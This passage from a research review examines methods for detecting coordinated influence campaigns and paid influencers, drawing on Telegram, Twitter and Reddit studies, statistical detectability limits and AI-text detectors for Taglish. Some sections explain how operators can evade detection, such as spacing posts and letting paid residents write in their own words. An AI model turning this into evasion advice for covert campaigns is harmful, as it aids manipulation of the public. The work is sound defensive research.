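| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Reworded posts about a named organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Uses vague claims with no distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day, in any wording or in two languages | 1.00 | Posts vague claims once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

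An operator with a language model can make the first three changes with almost no effort. The comparison of meanings was much more robust, and its AUC still looks respectable for a quiet campaign. But an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found at most one from the campaign. The rest would have been real channels that resembled one another more than the campaign's channels did.

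Those mistakes were more common for some groups of channels than others. When set to catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign whose members each wrote in their own voice, the detector also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little. The more general cause is that channels relaying the same few sources look coordinated.

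Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into a simulated Telegram, the "twin" of the title, where a language model imitated about 100 of the real channels. All the detectors failed there. The simulated channels wrote so much alike that their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real ones. In each of two runs, 15 simulated channels outside the campaign began repeating its claims, and the detector flagged 11 of them as members. This is only weak evidence that the detector mistakes persuaded channels for members, since it flagged more than half of all the innocent channels anyway. But that mistake would implicate an unpaid sympathiser whose posts resemble the campaign's because it persuaded her.

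### Paid residents who write their own posts

Suppose an agency in Manila pays twelve influencers to argue that a new maritime law will make fish more expensive. Each receives the same brief in a private chat. That week, each writes one post making the argument in her own words, with no link or hashtag, among about 30 posts on her usual subjects.

The researcher's table will contain the twelve paid posts, with their authors, times and text, but not the brief or the fee. Some of the influencers may be missing if the researcher kept only the most active accounts.

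The algorithm loses the group at the next step, when it compares accounts. The paid posts share no links, hashtags or reposts, so they add nothing to the similarity of any pair. If the women's other posts don't overlap either, every pair scores 0 and no threshold can recover the group.

Comparing posts by meaning could recover some of the loss, and the Telegram data give a rough idea of how much. For each pair of accounts, the detector in *TeleTwin* counts the posts that match in meaning within six hours and divides by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post totals. An account's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. In the best case for the detector, all twelve women post within the same six hours and every paid post matches every other. Each pair then gets 1/30, and each woman scores 0.17. Over a week, the median real channel in the Telegram data scored 0.14, and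 the top tenth scored above 0.44. Filipino influencers are not Telegram news channels, but on these figures the twelve women's scores would be too close to the median to stand out.

A client who asked for more posts would be easier to catch. If each woman published a paid post every day under the same conditions, her score would be about 1.2, well above the cutoff for the top tenth. The client can avoid this by asking for fewer posts or by letting the women post on different days, but the burst of attention would then be weaker.

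Some clients would give up that protection to make a hashtag trend. Philippine strategists, for example, often give influencers a hashtag and a time to post it. The women would then post the same hashtag within minutes of each other, and the algorithm would probably group them. If the hashtag trended, thousands of people with no connection to the agency would be using it too.

Even then, anyone inspecting the group would find twelve women with real names, years of family photographs and the same opinion about a law. Friends who had discussed the law over dinner could leave the same records.

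## Telling coordination from coincidence and from organic movements

A cluster of similar accounts can have an innocent explanation. The account holders may be friends who talk to each other, strangers who shared the same article because they read the same newspaper, or fan club members whose club asked them to post a hashtag at a set time. Mannocci and colleagues note that people coordinate online for activism, boycotts and protests as well as for manipulation. Panayiotou and colleagues warn that grassroots and orchestrated campaigns can leave the same pattern of many accounts sharing the same content within a short time.

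A good statistical test could avoid flagging the strangers, because they never coordinated. A test that flags the fan club is correct, because its members did coordinate, even if nobody paid or deceived them.

The usual algorithm can group accounts that have nothing to do with each other, because its clustering step will find groups in any network, even a randomly generated one. Modularity, the standard measure of how clear-cut the groups are, can also be high for random networks. Broniatowski (2021), in *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, tried to give one common signal, near-simultaneous link sharing, a firmer statistical basis. In October 2026, Iannucci and colleagues made a more general attempt in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, which asked how small or faint a coordinated group can be before no method can find it.

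### Testing a pair of accounts against chance

The researchers take two accounts that acted on the same item, such as a hashtag, and measure the average time between one account's action and the other's next one. They then keep the record of who acted on what but redraw the times at random, repeating this 100 times. The random times follow a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they acted independently.

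Suppose two accounts used a hashtag two minutes apart, and 4 of the 100 random versions put them at least that close together. The p-value is (4 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.05. A low p-value means that chance would seldom bring the two so close. If the pair has several items in common, the researchers combine the p-values into one and turn it into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2, and a p-value of 0.37 gives 0. If the null model is right, pairs of accounts that act independently score 0 on average. Pairs that never acted on the same item also score 0. An operation's signal strength is the average score among pairs of its own accounts.

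The result depends heavily on how the researchers redraw the times, and they compared four methods. If two people in Cebu share a news report at 8:05 and 8:07 in the evening, the uniform-modality null model moves each share to any moment in the period the data cover, which may be years, so the two-minute gap looks extraordinary. The uniform-account model keeps each share within that account's own active period. The account-activity model keeps the date and draws an hour at which the person usually posts on that day of the week, so two habitual evening users look less suspicious. The item-virality model draws from the times when anyone in the data shared that report, so the gap is unremarkable if most people shared it within an hour of publication.

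The researchers applied all four to the benchmark of 26 known Twitter operations and their control accounts. They looked at seven types of action: using a hashtag, sharing a link, mentioning an account, and replying to or reposting either a particular post or a particular account. For each operation, each type of action forms a layer and all the types pooled form another, which gave 199 layers in total.

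| Null model | Where the random times come from | Average signal of the operations | Layers where detection should be easy | Median F1, single types of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The whole period of the data | 3.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | The account's own active period | 2.57 | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | The same date, at the account's usual hours | 0.73 | 54% | 0.24 |
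| Item-virality | Times when anyone acted on the item | 0.37 | 36% | 0.18 |

The two uniform models find the strongest signals, but they also make ordinary people look synchronised. Control accounts should average 0 but scored above 0 in almost every layer under these models. The account-activity model removes much of this error but does not adjust for people reacting independently to breaking news. Control accounts therefore still scored slightly above 0 in all 71 layers based on links, replies to a post or reposts of a post.

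The item-virality model allows for breaking news, but it handles items badly when only two accounts acted on them, as was the case for many of the links and posts in the data. The random times for such an item can only come from those two moments, so the random gap is never longer than the real one. The p-value is then 1 and the score is −1, the lowest possible. If two fake accounts shared an obscure link within seconds of each other and nobody else shared it, the model would therefore count this as evidence of independence. The model found no signal at all in half the layers.

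None of the four allows for daily habits and breaking news at the same time. Iannucci and colleagues suggest building a model that does, but warn that it might also explain away real coordination.

### How small a group can hide

If every account is both a row and a column in a table of scores, a coordinated group is a block of raised scores among random ones. Statisticians call finding such a block the planted submatrix problem, and they already knew a good deal about when it can be solved. Iannucci and colleagues adapted their results to this kind of score. For a group of k accounts hidden among n, the theoretical limit is

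limit = the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n / k²

Below this signal strength, no test can reliably tell whether a group exists. Any test's chance of a false alarm plus its chance of missing a real group is at least 0.34. The first expression grows with n because a larger population contains more possible groups, some of which will score well by luck. It shrinks with k because a larger group has more pairs to average over. The second expression sets the threshold for large groups because they noticeably raise the total of all the scores.

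A test that could in theory find a group may still take too long to run. The signal from which fast tests work is

fast tests = the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The first expression is for a spectral test, which uses the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the strongest single pattern in it. The second is for a test that checks whether the sum of all the scores is too high. Iannucci and colleagues call detection impossible below the theoretical limit, hard between that limit and the threshold for fast tests, and easy above that threshold.

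In a population of 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these figures:

| Size of the hidden group | Theoretical limit | Fast tests work from |
|---|---|---|
| 200 accounts | √(2 × ln 50 / 199) ≈ 0.20 | 0.36 (adding up scores) |
| 20 accounts | √(2 × ln 500 / 19) ≈ 0.81 | 100 / 19 ≈ 5.3 (spectral) |

Under the account-activity model, the known operations had an average signal of 0.73 per layer. At that strength, the smallest group that any test could detect is about 24 accounts, and the smallest that fast tests could detect is about 140. A group of 200 is therefore easy to detect, while a group of 20 falls just below the limit.

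These formulas are large-sample approximations. Across the real layers, the exact limit was between 0.54 and 1.10 times the formula's value, with the largest differences for groups of fewer than ten accounts. For 20 accounts among 10,000, solving the full equation lowers the limit from 0.81 to about 0.73, which equals the average signal, so that group is better described as borderline than as impossible to detect.

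The range between the thresholds is also uncertain. For the group of 20 accounts, a search of every possible combination is guaranteed to reveal the group only if the signal is above about 1.14, and that search would have to check about 4 × 10^61 combinations. Nobody has proved whether any test works between the limit and 1.14. For groups smaller than the square root of the population (here, 100 accounts), "hard" means only that these two fast tests fail, and someone may find a better one.

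The theory makes several assumptions that don't hold for real data. It treats the scores of different pairs as independent, although A's scores with B and with C both depend on when A posts. It also assumes that there is a single group whose members all behave alike, and that every pair has at least one item in common. Most real pairs have nothing in common, which makes the table less noisy, so a group may be detectable at a weaker signal than the formulas suggest. An "easy" verdict is therefore more trustworthy than an "impossible" one.

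Detecting a group shows only that it exists. An investigator who wants to act on the result also needs to name its members, which is at least as difficult.

None of this helps detect campaigns like the one that paid twelve influencers to post in their own words, because their participants never act on the same item.

### Dense groups of the wrong accounts

The theory predicted failure well. On single types of action that were hard or impossible according to the theory, the spectral method's median F1 score was at most 0.04. On the easy ones, the median was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model. The highest median for any one type of action was 0.62, for reposts of the same post with the uniform-account model.

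The spectral method always returns a group, so Iannucci and colleagues tested whether a group's density indicates that it is the right one. They shuffled the scores among the pairs 100 times and found that the group in the real data was almost always denser than the groups in the shuffled data, even when it was the wrong group. For example, the account-activity model put 51 layers in the impossible category. A search that did not know the group's size found a significantly dense set in 47 of them, but only 15 of the 51 sets contained more of the operation's accounts than would be plausible by chance. The median F1 score was 0.

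Pooling all types of action gave the same result. Detection should have been easy for most of the 26 operations, yet only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical flagged set belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The rest were controls, and the flagged sets had a signal 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operation's own accounts. The researchers don't say who these controls were. They could have been spammers whom the benchmark wrongly counts as ordinary users, or fans or activists. Either way, someone who took the densest group to be the operation would usually have accused the wrong accounts.

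Pooling should have helped, because in theory combining M types of action divides every threshold by √M. Using all seven should therefore make a group detectable at about 38% of the signal it would otherwise need. An operation with a signal of 0.5 in each of the seven would have a combined signal of 7 × 0.5 / √7, or about 1.3.

Pooling works only if the same accounts coordinate equally in every type of action. In the data, each type involved a different part of the operation, and the typical pair of accounts had items in common in only 1.34 of the seven types. If all the coordination is in hashtags, with a signal of 2, noise from the other six types dilutes the combined signal to 2 / √7, or about 0.76. Every operation that was easy to detect with pooling was already easy to detect from at least one type of action alone. Mannocci and colleagues also lost groups when they merged types of action.

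### Only the operations that platforms caught

In the table above, the crudest null models, which ignore daily habits and breaking news, were the best at separating operations from controls. This result is suspicious because a more realistic model of ordinary behaviour should help if the operations were trying to blend in.

Iannucci and colleagues think this points to a problem with the benchmark. Part of the problem is that Seckin and colleagues had much longer records for the operations than for the controls. Suppose two accounts share a link two hours apart. If each account's record covers one day, random timing would put them that close about 16% of the time. If each record covers five years, the chance is about 1 in 11,000, so the same behaviour looks far more coordinated in the accounts with longer records.

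The researchers' second explanation, which affects nearly all research in this field, is that the labelled operations are the ones Twitter caught. These operations "are not hiding in the timing patterns of organic accounts", and operations that hide better may be missing from the data because Twitter never found them. If so, the average signal of 0.73 is too high for undetected campaigns, and the smallest detectable group is larger than in the worked example.

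Iannucci and colleagues call for new benchmarks with more varied strategies. The largest gap is probably the lack of paid residents who post under their own names, and including them would require records of who was paid.

### States that seemed to cooperate

The lack of a comparison group led one study to make a claim that later work failed to reproduce. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined about 120 million tweets from 84,262 accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed operations. It reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

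Their method counted every retweet, reply, mention or quote between accounts from two states' operations as coordination, which assumed the conclusion. The Cuban accounts interacted with other states' operations 6,649 times in about 4.8 million tweets, or roughly once in 720. Accounts that post constantly about Latin American politics will sometimes reply to one another without any arrangement between governments. Some of the counted replies may have been hostile, because Twitter had described the joint operation from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as targeting Iran, which is also among the thirteen.

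Two years later, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with control accounts from the benchmark. Each account's score for retweets and replies was the share of its activity directed at the other state's accounts, multiplied by the share of those accounts' posts that it engaged with. If an operation has published 100 posts, an account that retweets five of them and makes ten retweets in total scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An account that also retweets five of them but makes 1,000 retweets in total scores 0.00025. The same five retweets count for less from the busier account because it will come across more posts of every kind.

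They also compared accounts by hashtags, links, wording and reposts. For each pair of states, they tested whether the operations' accounts scored higher than the controls. None of the 197 tests was significant. The operations scored higher in only nine, and the lowest p-value among those was 0.39. The retweets and replies between the Egyptian–Emirati operation and one from Qatar had looked suspicious in the overall totals, but their p-values were 0.49 and 0.44.

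The result removes the evidence for cooperation between the states that Pantè and colleagues tested, but it doesn't prove that none of them cooperated. The Qatari operation had only 29 accounts, so the test could miss a real link. The benchmark also has no data for six of the original thirteen states, including Saudi Arabia, whose accounts interacted most with other states' operations.

### Parliaments, protesters and film fans

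Control accounts belong to individuals who happened to use the same hashtag. Genuine communities are a harder comparison because their members know each other and act together on purpose. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared ten state-backed Twitter campaigns with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers, and a random set of accounts.

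One study built six networks for each community or campaign, for each day or week, based on actions such as retweeting one another or posting the same link within a minute. It summarised each network in seven numbers, such as its number of accounts and the size of its largest connected group, and trained a program on the resulting 42 numbers to tell campaigns from communities.

When the program had already seen earlier activity from the same campaigns and communities, its F1 score was 0.98. On campaigns and communities it had never seen, the best F1 score was 0.71, with a precision of 0.60. Campaigns made up a quarter of the examples in that test. When they made up a tenth, and the researchers trained the program on fewer of them, precision fell to 0.28. Their share on a real platform would be far smaller.

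On three of the ten days when the program most often mistook a community for a campaign, the cause was obvious. On two of them Congress was reacting to the president, once to his 2019 State of the Union address and once to his declaration of a national emergency, and on the third British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no event to explain the mistakes on the other seven days, which were fairly quiet. They concluded that coordination is a matter of degree, and that forcing a yes-or-no answer would exaggerate how many accounts belong to campaigns.

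Protest movements look even more like coordinated campaigns. Ng and Carley (2022), in *A Combined Synchronization Index for Grassroots Activism on Social Media*, measured how often Twitter users posted the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes of one another during six events, including protests against COVID-19 lockdowns, the attack on the US Capitol, and the release of the film *Black Panther*. The average synchronisation index was 11.92 for humans and 10.19 for bots. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap means little, but the results don't support the idea that bots do most synchronised posting.

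Ng and Carley suggest that people who match on several kinds of action are more likely to be coordinating deliberately. But in their data, only 4% of the synchronised users in the Capitol dataset matched on more than one kind of action, compared with 39% in the *Black Panther* dataset. Film fans could have been far more organised than the Capitol users, but enthusiasm for the film probably led people to use the same hashtags, links and names without any plan.

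Their definition of organic activity also limits what the study can show about hired people. They counted an account as inorganic if bot-detection software scored it above 0.70 and as organic otherwise, so a Filipino operator typing comments for a marketing firm would have counted as organic.

Because operators can easily change when they post, newer work looks for signs that are harder to fake. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) uses 11.2 million posts from 16,169 popular English-language Pages to look for very regular statistical patterns in how fast and how often Pages share links. Such regularity may well reveal central control, but that isn't enough to identify a covert campaign, because a media company that schedules posts for all its Pages from one office also has central control.

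Neither Vargas and colleagues nor Ng and Carley compared a paid campaign by real residents with an unpaid movement on the same side of the same issue. That comparison would show whether paid participants behave differently in public from unpaid ones, but researchers would first need to know who had been paid.

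## Classifying single accounts and texts

A resident who is paid to post alone has no group for a coordination algorithm to detect, but a classifier can still use her account's history because it evaluates one account or text at a time. To build a classifier, researchers again start from known operation accounts and controls. They turn each account into a row of numbers, called features, and train a program to find combinations of features that separate the two groups. They then test the program on accounts they left out of training.

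| Feature | What the program measures | What a paid resident might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Vocabulary, subjects, or an embedding of the posts | Her own style, perhaps with a new subject |
| Timing | Hours of activity and gaps between posts | Her usual hours, unless the client sets a time |
| Sequence of actions | When she starts a discussion, comments, replies or waits | Her usual habits |
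| Posting software | The app that sent each post | The ordinary phone app, unless an agency posts for her |
| Change over time | How much one period differs from the next | Perhaps a jump when the payments begin |

### Russian trolls on Reddit

In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether the order of a user's actions can identify a troll. Reddit had listed 944 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran covert campaigns on social media. Most had no visible activity left, so the researchers used the 99 that had at least ten interactions. They compared these with 11,965 ordinary users from 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as news and politics.

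The researchers recorded each history as a chain of situations and responses. There are 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and six responses, such as starting a thread or waiting for an answer. A table of 12 × 6 = 72 probabilities summarises how the user behaves. The only information it contains about content is whether replies agreed or disagreed.

Each test matched the 99 trolls with 99 ordinary users whose histories were about as long. The best version reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two groups) of 94.9%, against 91.2% for a classifier that used embeddings of the text. When the classifiers saw only a user's first three actions, one that used simple counts of actions scored 91.4%, against 74.2% for the text classifier. Trolls often began by opening several threads in quick succession, while most new users started by replying to somebody.

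Fifty of the 99 troll accounts mainly started threads and another 31 mainly commented on the opening post. Neither group held many conversations, and trolls were about twice as likely as other users to post again within a minute. These habits suit an employee with a message to spread. Their activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which the researchers interpret as an effort to reach Americans in the morning. The peak also fell in mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the agency had its offices, so ordinary working hours could explain it just as well.

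The classifier labelled three of the 99 accounts as ordinary every time. They mostly replied to other people, and their posts showed no clear signs of a state campaign. Reddit may have listed them by mistake or identified them from private data such as IP addresses. If Reddit was right, the classifier can miss trolls who chat like ordinary users.

A resident who starts selling posts on an old account is closer to the hijacked accounts that the researchers simulated in another experiment. Each account's 100 actions followed an ordinary user's habits at first and a troll's afterwards. With 10% ordinary activity, the median F1 was 90.1%. With 50%, it was 86.1%, slightly below the text classifier's 86.6%, and the results varied more from run to run. The simulation went no higher than 60% ordinary activity. If one post in 30 is paid, about 97% of a resident's recent activity is ordinary, and she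 writes the paid posts with her own habits rather than a troll's.

### Changes over an account's life

An operator who buys or repurposes an account may change its routine. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) used such changes as a feature for detecting manipulation. They wrote each Twitter account's actions as a string of letters, such as T for a new post, r for a repost and p for a reply. In the version that worked best on influence campaigns, they split the string wherever the user had paused for more than an hour and compared each session with the next.

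The comparison relies on file compression, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. If two sessions take up 40 and 50 bytes when compressed separately and 60 when compressed together, the distance between them is

(60 − 40) / 50 = 0.4

The distance between two sessions is near 0 if they follow the same routine and near 1 if they are unrelated. The researchers repeated this for content type (plain text, links, hashtags, images). They sorted each account's distances into ten bins for actions and ten for content, which gave 20 features. The classifier then labelled each account based on the accounts with the most similar features.

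The classifier's F1 score averaged 0.88 across 32 campaigns, with equal numbers of operation and control accounts. Detection based on accounts reposting the same posts averaged 0.53, and detection based on synchronised activity averaged 0.76. But in each test the classifier was trained on all the other labelled accounts in the same campaign, which an investigator of a new campaign wouldn't have. Accounts within a campaign changed in similar ways and the patterns differed between campaigns, so a classifier that scores well on one campaign may not recognise the next.

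In one Venezuelan and one Ugandan campaign, the operation's accounts changed their actions over time much as the control accounts did. Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest that such cases are hard because some campaigns employ real people, and cite Ong and Cabañes's fieldwork in the Philippines. This is plausible, but they had no evidence about who was posting in either campaign. The classifier still scored 0.87 on both, and in the Venezuelan campaign the type of content differed clearly from the controls'.

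Looking for shared reposts did better, scoring 0.95 for the Venezuelan campaign and 0.99 for the Ugandan one. The accounts in both campaigns were harder to recognise individually than as a group. A client who lets each resident write her own posts removes the chance to recognise them as a group.

### The software behind a post

Twitter used to publish the name of the app that sent each post. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* covers the apps used in 43 campaigns that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. Some names came close to identifying the organiser. In a Venezuelan campaign, 28 accounts posted through five apps with political names, one of them PSUV, the initials of the ruling party. Other names, such as "Twitter for I phone 0", imitated those of official apps.

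The apps that accounts used also revealed shared control. In a campaign from Ecuador, 260 accounts had identical patterns of app use, and about 17% of all possible pairs among them had closely matching levels of activity. But app use can also link unrelated accounts. The researchers' method grouped Turkish and Russian apps together only because both shared users with Hootsuite, a commercial tool for scheduling posts that many legitimate businesses use.

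They also added app use to five other signals, including shared links and hashtags, and tested the combination on the benchmark's 26 labelled campaigns. The median AUC rose from 0.56, little better than guessing, to 0.64. Outsiders can't repeat the test on newer campaigns because X no longer provides the app's name. A platform that kept this record could use it to detect an agency that schedules posts for its influencers, but an influencer typing on her own phone would look like any other user.

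### AI-written Tagalog and Taglish

The "High Five" campaign used ChatGPT to write comments in English and Taglish, so a detector of AI-written text is one possible tool. Such detectors learn from large collections of human writing and of machine writing on similar subjects. The best are now very accurate on long English prose. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that their company's detector has a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%.

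Outside evidence supports the low rate of false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or about 8%. On AI-written text in languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% and the open detector 36.3%.

Neither result is much help in judging a Filipino comment section. Most of the High Five comments had ten words or fewer, and Pangram requires at least 50 because very short texts provide too little context for a judgement (Masrour, *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count*). The Pangram 4 model card, quoted in *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), also lists "short conversational replies" among the texts that are outside its main scope or more prone to error. An investigator could combine a profile's comments to reach 50 words, but the published error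 rates don't apply to text assembled that way.

Language is a second obstacle. Pangram's *Multilingual AI Detector* lists 24 supported languages, not including Tagalog, though the company believes its detectors can also work on other languages. In the *Pangram 3.1* model card, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) invite users to request an evaluation but give no error rate for Tagalog. According to *Batayan* (2025), a set of language tests for Filipino, Tagalog has plenty of text but few datasets and tools, and people in the Philippines commonly mix languages.

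There is little direct evidence on detecting AI-generated text in Filipino, and most of it is discouraging. In *Detecting AI-Generated Filipino Text*, Ong and Cheng (2025) asked seven language models whether people or machines had written Filipino news articles. (This is Camron Ong, not the scholar who interviewed the strategists.) The models were right 27% to 47% of the time, and five of them labeled most articles human-written. These were general-purpose models, not trained detectors, and the articles were presumably much longer than a comment.

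False positives from AI-text detectors can also harm Filipinos who write in English. Bendo (2026), in *False Positives in AI Writing Detection*, ran ten genuine essays by Filipino college students through two detectors, ZeroGPT and Copyleaks. A Mindanao Times column, *When AI Detectors Fail Filipinos*, apparently describes the same study and reports that the tools wrongly flagged half the essays. With only ten essays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The choice of tool also matters, since Emi and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 flagged none of 91 essays by non-native writers of English.

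Research on Kazakh, which also has few labelled datasets, shows more clearly how detectors fail. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), detectors trained on English flagged honest Kazakh writers' work as machine-written and missed machine text. Detectors retrained on Kazakh wrongly flagged short human texts and failed when the text was in a different alphabet. The researchers think most of these problems are fixable, partly by setting the detection threshold using local human writing. Comments that Filipinos wrote before ChatGPT existed could serve the same purpose for Taglish.

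Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not show who, if anyone, paid for a single post. A volunteer may use ChatGPT to tidy her grammar, while the Philippine influencers who took political money often wrote their own posts. Machine-written text is useful evidence when dozens of supposedly independent profiles produce it in bulk.

### Models that look for hidden advertising

Research on influencer marketing is more relevant because it tries to detect undisclosed fees. Simple rules catch obvious cues, such as a discount code or the hashtag #ad. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) describes how trained models can pick up subtler patterns in the text, the pictures and an influencer's connections to brands.

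It is difficult to find examples to train a classifier on. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) trained a language model to tell disclosed advertisements from posts without a disclosure. Because the posts without a disclosure included hidden advertisements, some advertisements were labelled as ordinary posts in the training data. The researchers labelled a separate sample by hand to test how well the model recognised hidden advertisements.

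Their paper cites an earlier estimate that 17.7% of all Instagram posts are undisclosed advertisements. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) gives the same figure as the share of the studied influencers' undeclared posts that are hidden advertisements. The second claim covers a narrower set of posts, and neither covers political work.

Political campaigns give these models even less to learn from. A post praising a new maritime law has no product, price or discount code. Openly sponsored political posts could serve as training examples, but Philippine candidates did not declare their paid influencers in 2022. A model trained on product advertisements would have to identify paid posts expressing opinions that many people hold without being paid.

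### Language models as judges

Investigators can also give a large language model someone's posts and ask whether the author looks like a paid propagandist. The model needs no special training, can read thousands of posts, and can give reasons that a person can check. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models helped detect operations when researchers also supplied account data and network connections as text.

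The evidence from advertising is less encouraging about detecting hidden payments. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* summarises a 2025 study in which Gui and colleagues asked language models to decide whether posts were advertisements and to give legal reasons for their answers. The models did much worse on ambiguous posts, and misidentified cues most often when the advertising was hidden.

Language models' weak Filipino used to be another problem. In *FilBench* (2025), a test of 27 models on Filipino tasks, the best one, GPT-4o, scored 72%. Today's models are far stronger, so language may no longer be the main obstacle. But even a model fluent in Taglish can't detect a payment that a post doesn't mention. It can identify posts that repeat Beijing's position on the South China Sea, but, as with Cabato's five questions, that doesn't show whether anyone paid for them.

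### Cyabra's claims

Commercial firms sell judgements of this kind to governments, companies and the media. Cyabra, an American disinformation analytics firm, told Reuters in 2025 that a surge of fake accounts, probably linked to Beijing, had accused President Marcos of corruption and drug addiction on X during the midterm election campaign. The reporters saw many unsubstantiated posts making such accusations but could not verify that the influence campaign existed.

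The network that PressOne.PH uncovered supports part of Cyabra's claim, because its apparently fake accounts called Marcos a drug user. It doesn't confirm the scale Cyabra described or the link to Beijing. The Reuters article doesn't list the accounts Cyabra identified, give an error rate or explain what connected them to China. Cyabra also sells detection services, so it has a commercial interest in finding such accounts.

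Pangram also sells its product, but its model cards list false positive rates for different kinds of writing. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate on poetry fell from 3.5% in one version to 0.49% in a later one. Customers can see where the tool is weak, and researchers can test the claims. Firms that label accounts as fake could publish the same information, though it is much harder to establish which accounts really are fake.

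### Why similar behaviour limits every classifier

Classifiers need the two groups to differ in order to score well. The Reddit study compared employees of a troll company with a broad sample of users. It is much harder to separate residents who are paid to support a policy from residents who support it without pay, and if the two groups behave almost alike in public, there is a mathematical limit on how well any classifier can do.

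Suppose a researcher sorts everyone who supports a law by how they post about it:

| Public behaviour | Paid supporters | Unpaid supporters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional posts | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| Steady posting | 40% | 45% | −5 points |
| Sudden burst of posts | 15% | 5% | +10 points |

The total variation distance between the groups is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.1. A distance of 0 means the groups behave identically, and 1 means they have no behaviour in common.

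A classifier that sees only this behaviour cannot tell apart two people in the same row. Each row it flags adds the paid percentage to its recall and the unpaid percentage to its false positive rate. Flagging the last row therefore puts recall 10 points ahead of the false positive rate, and flagging either of the others narrows the lead. Flagging a random part of a row gives only part of that row's difference. No strategy can do better than

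recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

With a distance of 0.1, a detector that catches 15% of paid accounts must flag at least 5% of unpaid ones. If it also flags the steady posters, it flags 55% of the paid accounts and 50% of the unpaid ones. The same reasoning applies to real histories, though a table of them would need millions of rows instead of three. Because unpaid supporters usually outnumber paid ones, the 5% could still contain more people than the 15%.

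A better algorithm can't get around the limit, because the distance depends on the behaviour being classified. New kinds of evidence can, because they distinguish accounts that otherwise look the same. Two women who post identically may differ in which app they use or who sends them money. A longer history can also help. If posts are independent, the distance for ten posts can be up to ten times the distance for one, so a small but persistent difference may eventually become detectable.

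The formula also gives a minimum distance from a classifier's test results. With groups of equal size, a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a recall about 90 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the Reddit trolls and the ordinary users were roughly 0.9 apart or more. None of the studies of troll accounts gives this distance for paid and unpaid supporters of the same cause, so the 0.1 is an illustration, and the real distance could be much smaller or larger.

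### Traces that payment may leave

The distance may well be larger, because a client who pays for posts wants something that volunteers weren't already providing. Payment may lead to an abrupt change of subject, wording from a shared brief, or posts at agreed times.

The evidence for a change of subject is mostly anecdotal, such as the story of the famous influencer who switched sides for P500,000 a month. Followers could see the reversal, but unpaid people change sides too. Ariyarathne and colleagues leave changes of topic to future work, and their features record whether a post contains a link or a picture, not what it is about. Any test for such changes would also have to allow for breaking news.

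There is better evidence that shared briefs can be detected. Meta concluded that the African freelancers were working for the same client because their advertisements were nearly identical, but the client had apparently supplied the wording. When influencers write in their own style, a classifier can find only the shared argument, which sincere supporters also use.

Posting schedules leave traces when the client needs many people to post at once, as when a hashtag launches at an agreed hour. InfinitUs also set its staff a monthly quota, but they ran fake profiles. A real influencer's quota might be as small as one post a week.

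Clients can remove each of these traces, but only by giving up some of the attention that a sudden burst attracts or some control over the message. Paid and unpaid accounts therefore probably differ more during a one-day push than during months of quiet persuasion. To measure the difference, researchers would need to match each resident confirmed to have been paid with an unpaid supporter who has a similar following and posted in the same weeks. The Philippine disclosure rule might have produced a list of paid residents in 2022 if candidates had obeyed it. Without such a list, the names would have to come from contracts, bank records or people willing to talk.

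## Establishing who is paying

To prove that a campaign is directed from abroad, an investigator needs evidence of payments and instructions, which usually pass outside the platforms where the posts appear. Proving who is paying takes records that other people hold, and most of them have a reason to keep those records private.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
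|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | The client and the firm | Someone may have forged them, and they describe promised work, which the firm may not have done |
| Payment records | Banks, payment apps, payer and payee | They show that money moved, but not always what it bought, and the payer may be a front |
| Company registers | Governments, often with public access | They name directors, who may be stand-ins, and don't list clients |
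| Operators' own reports | The firm and its client | The firm has a reason to exaggerate |
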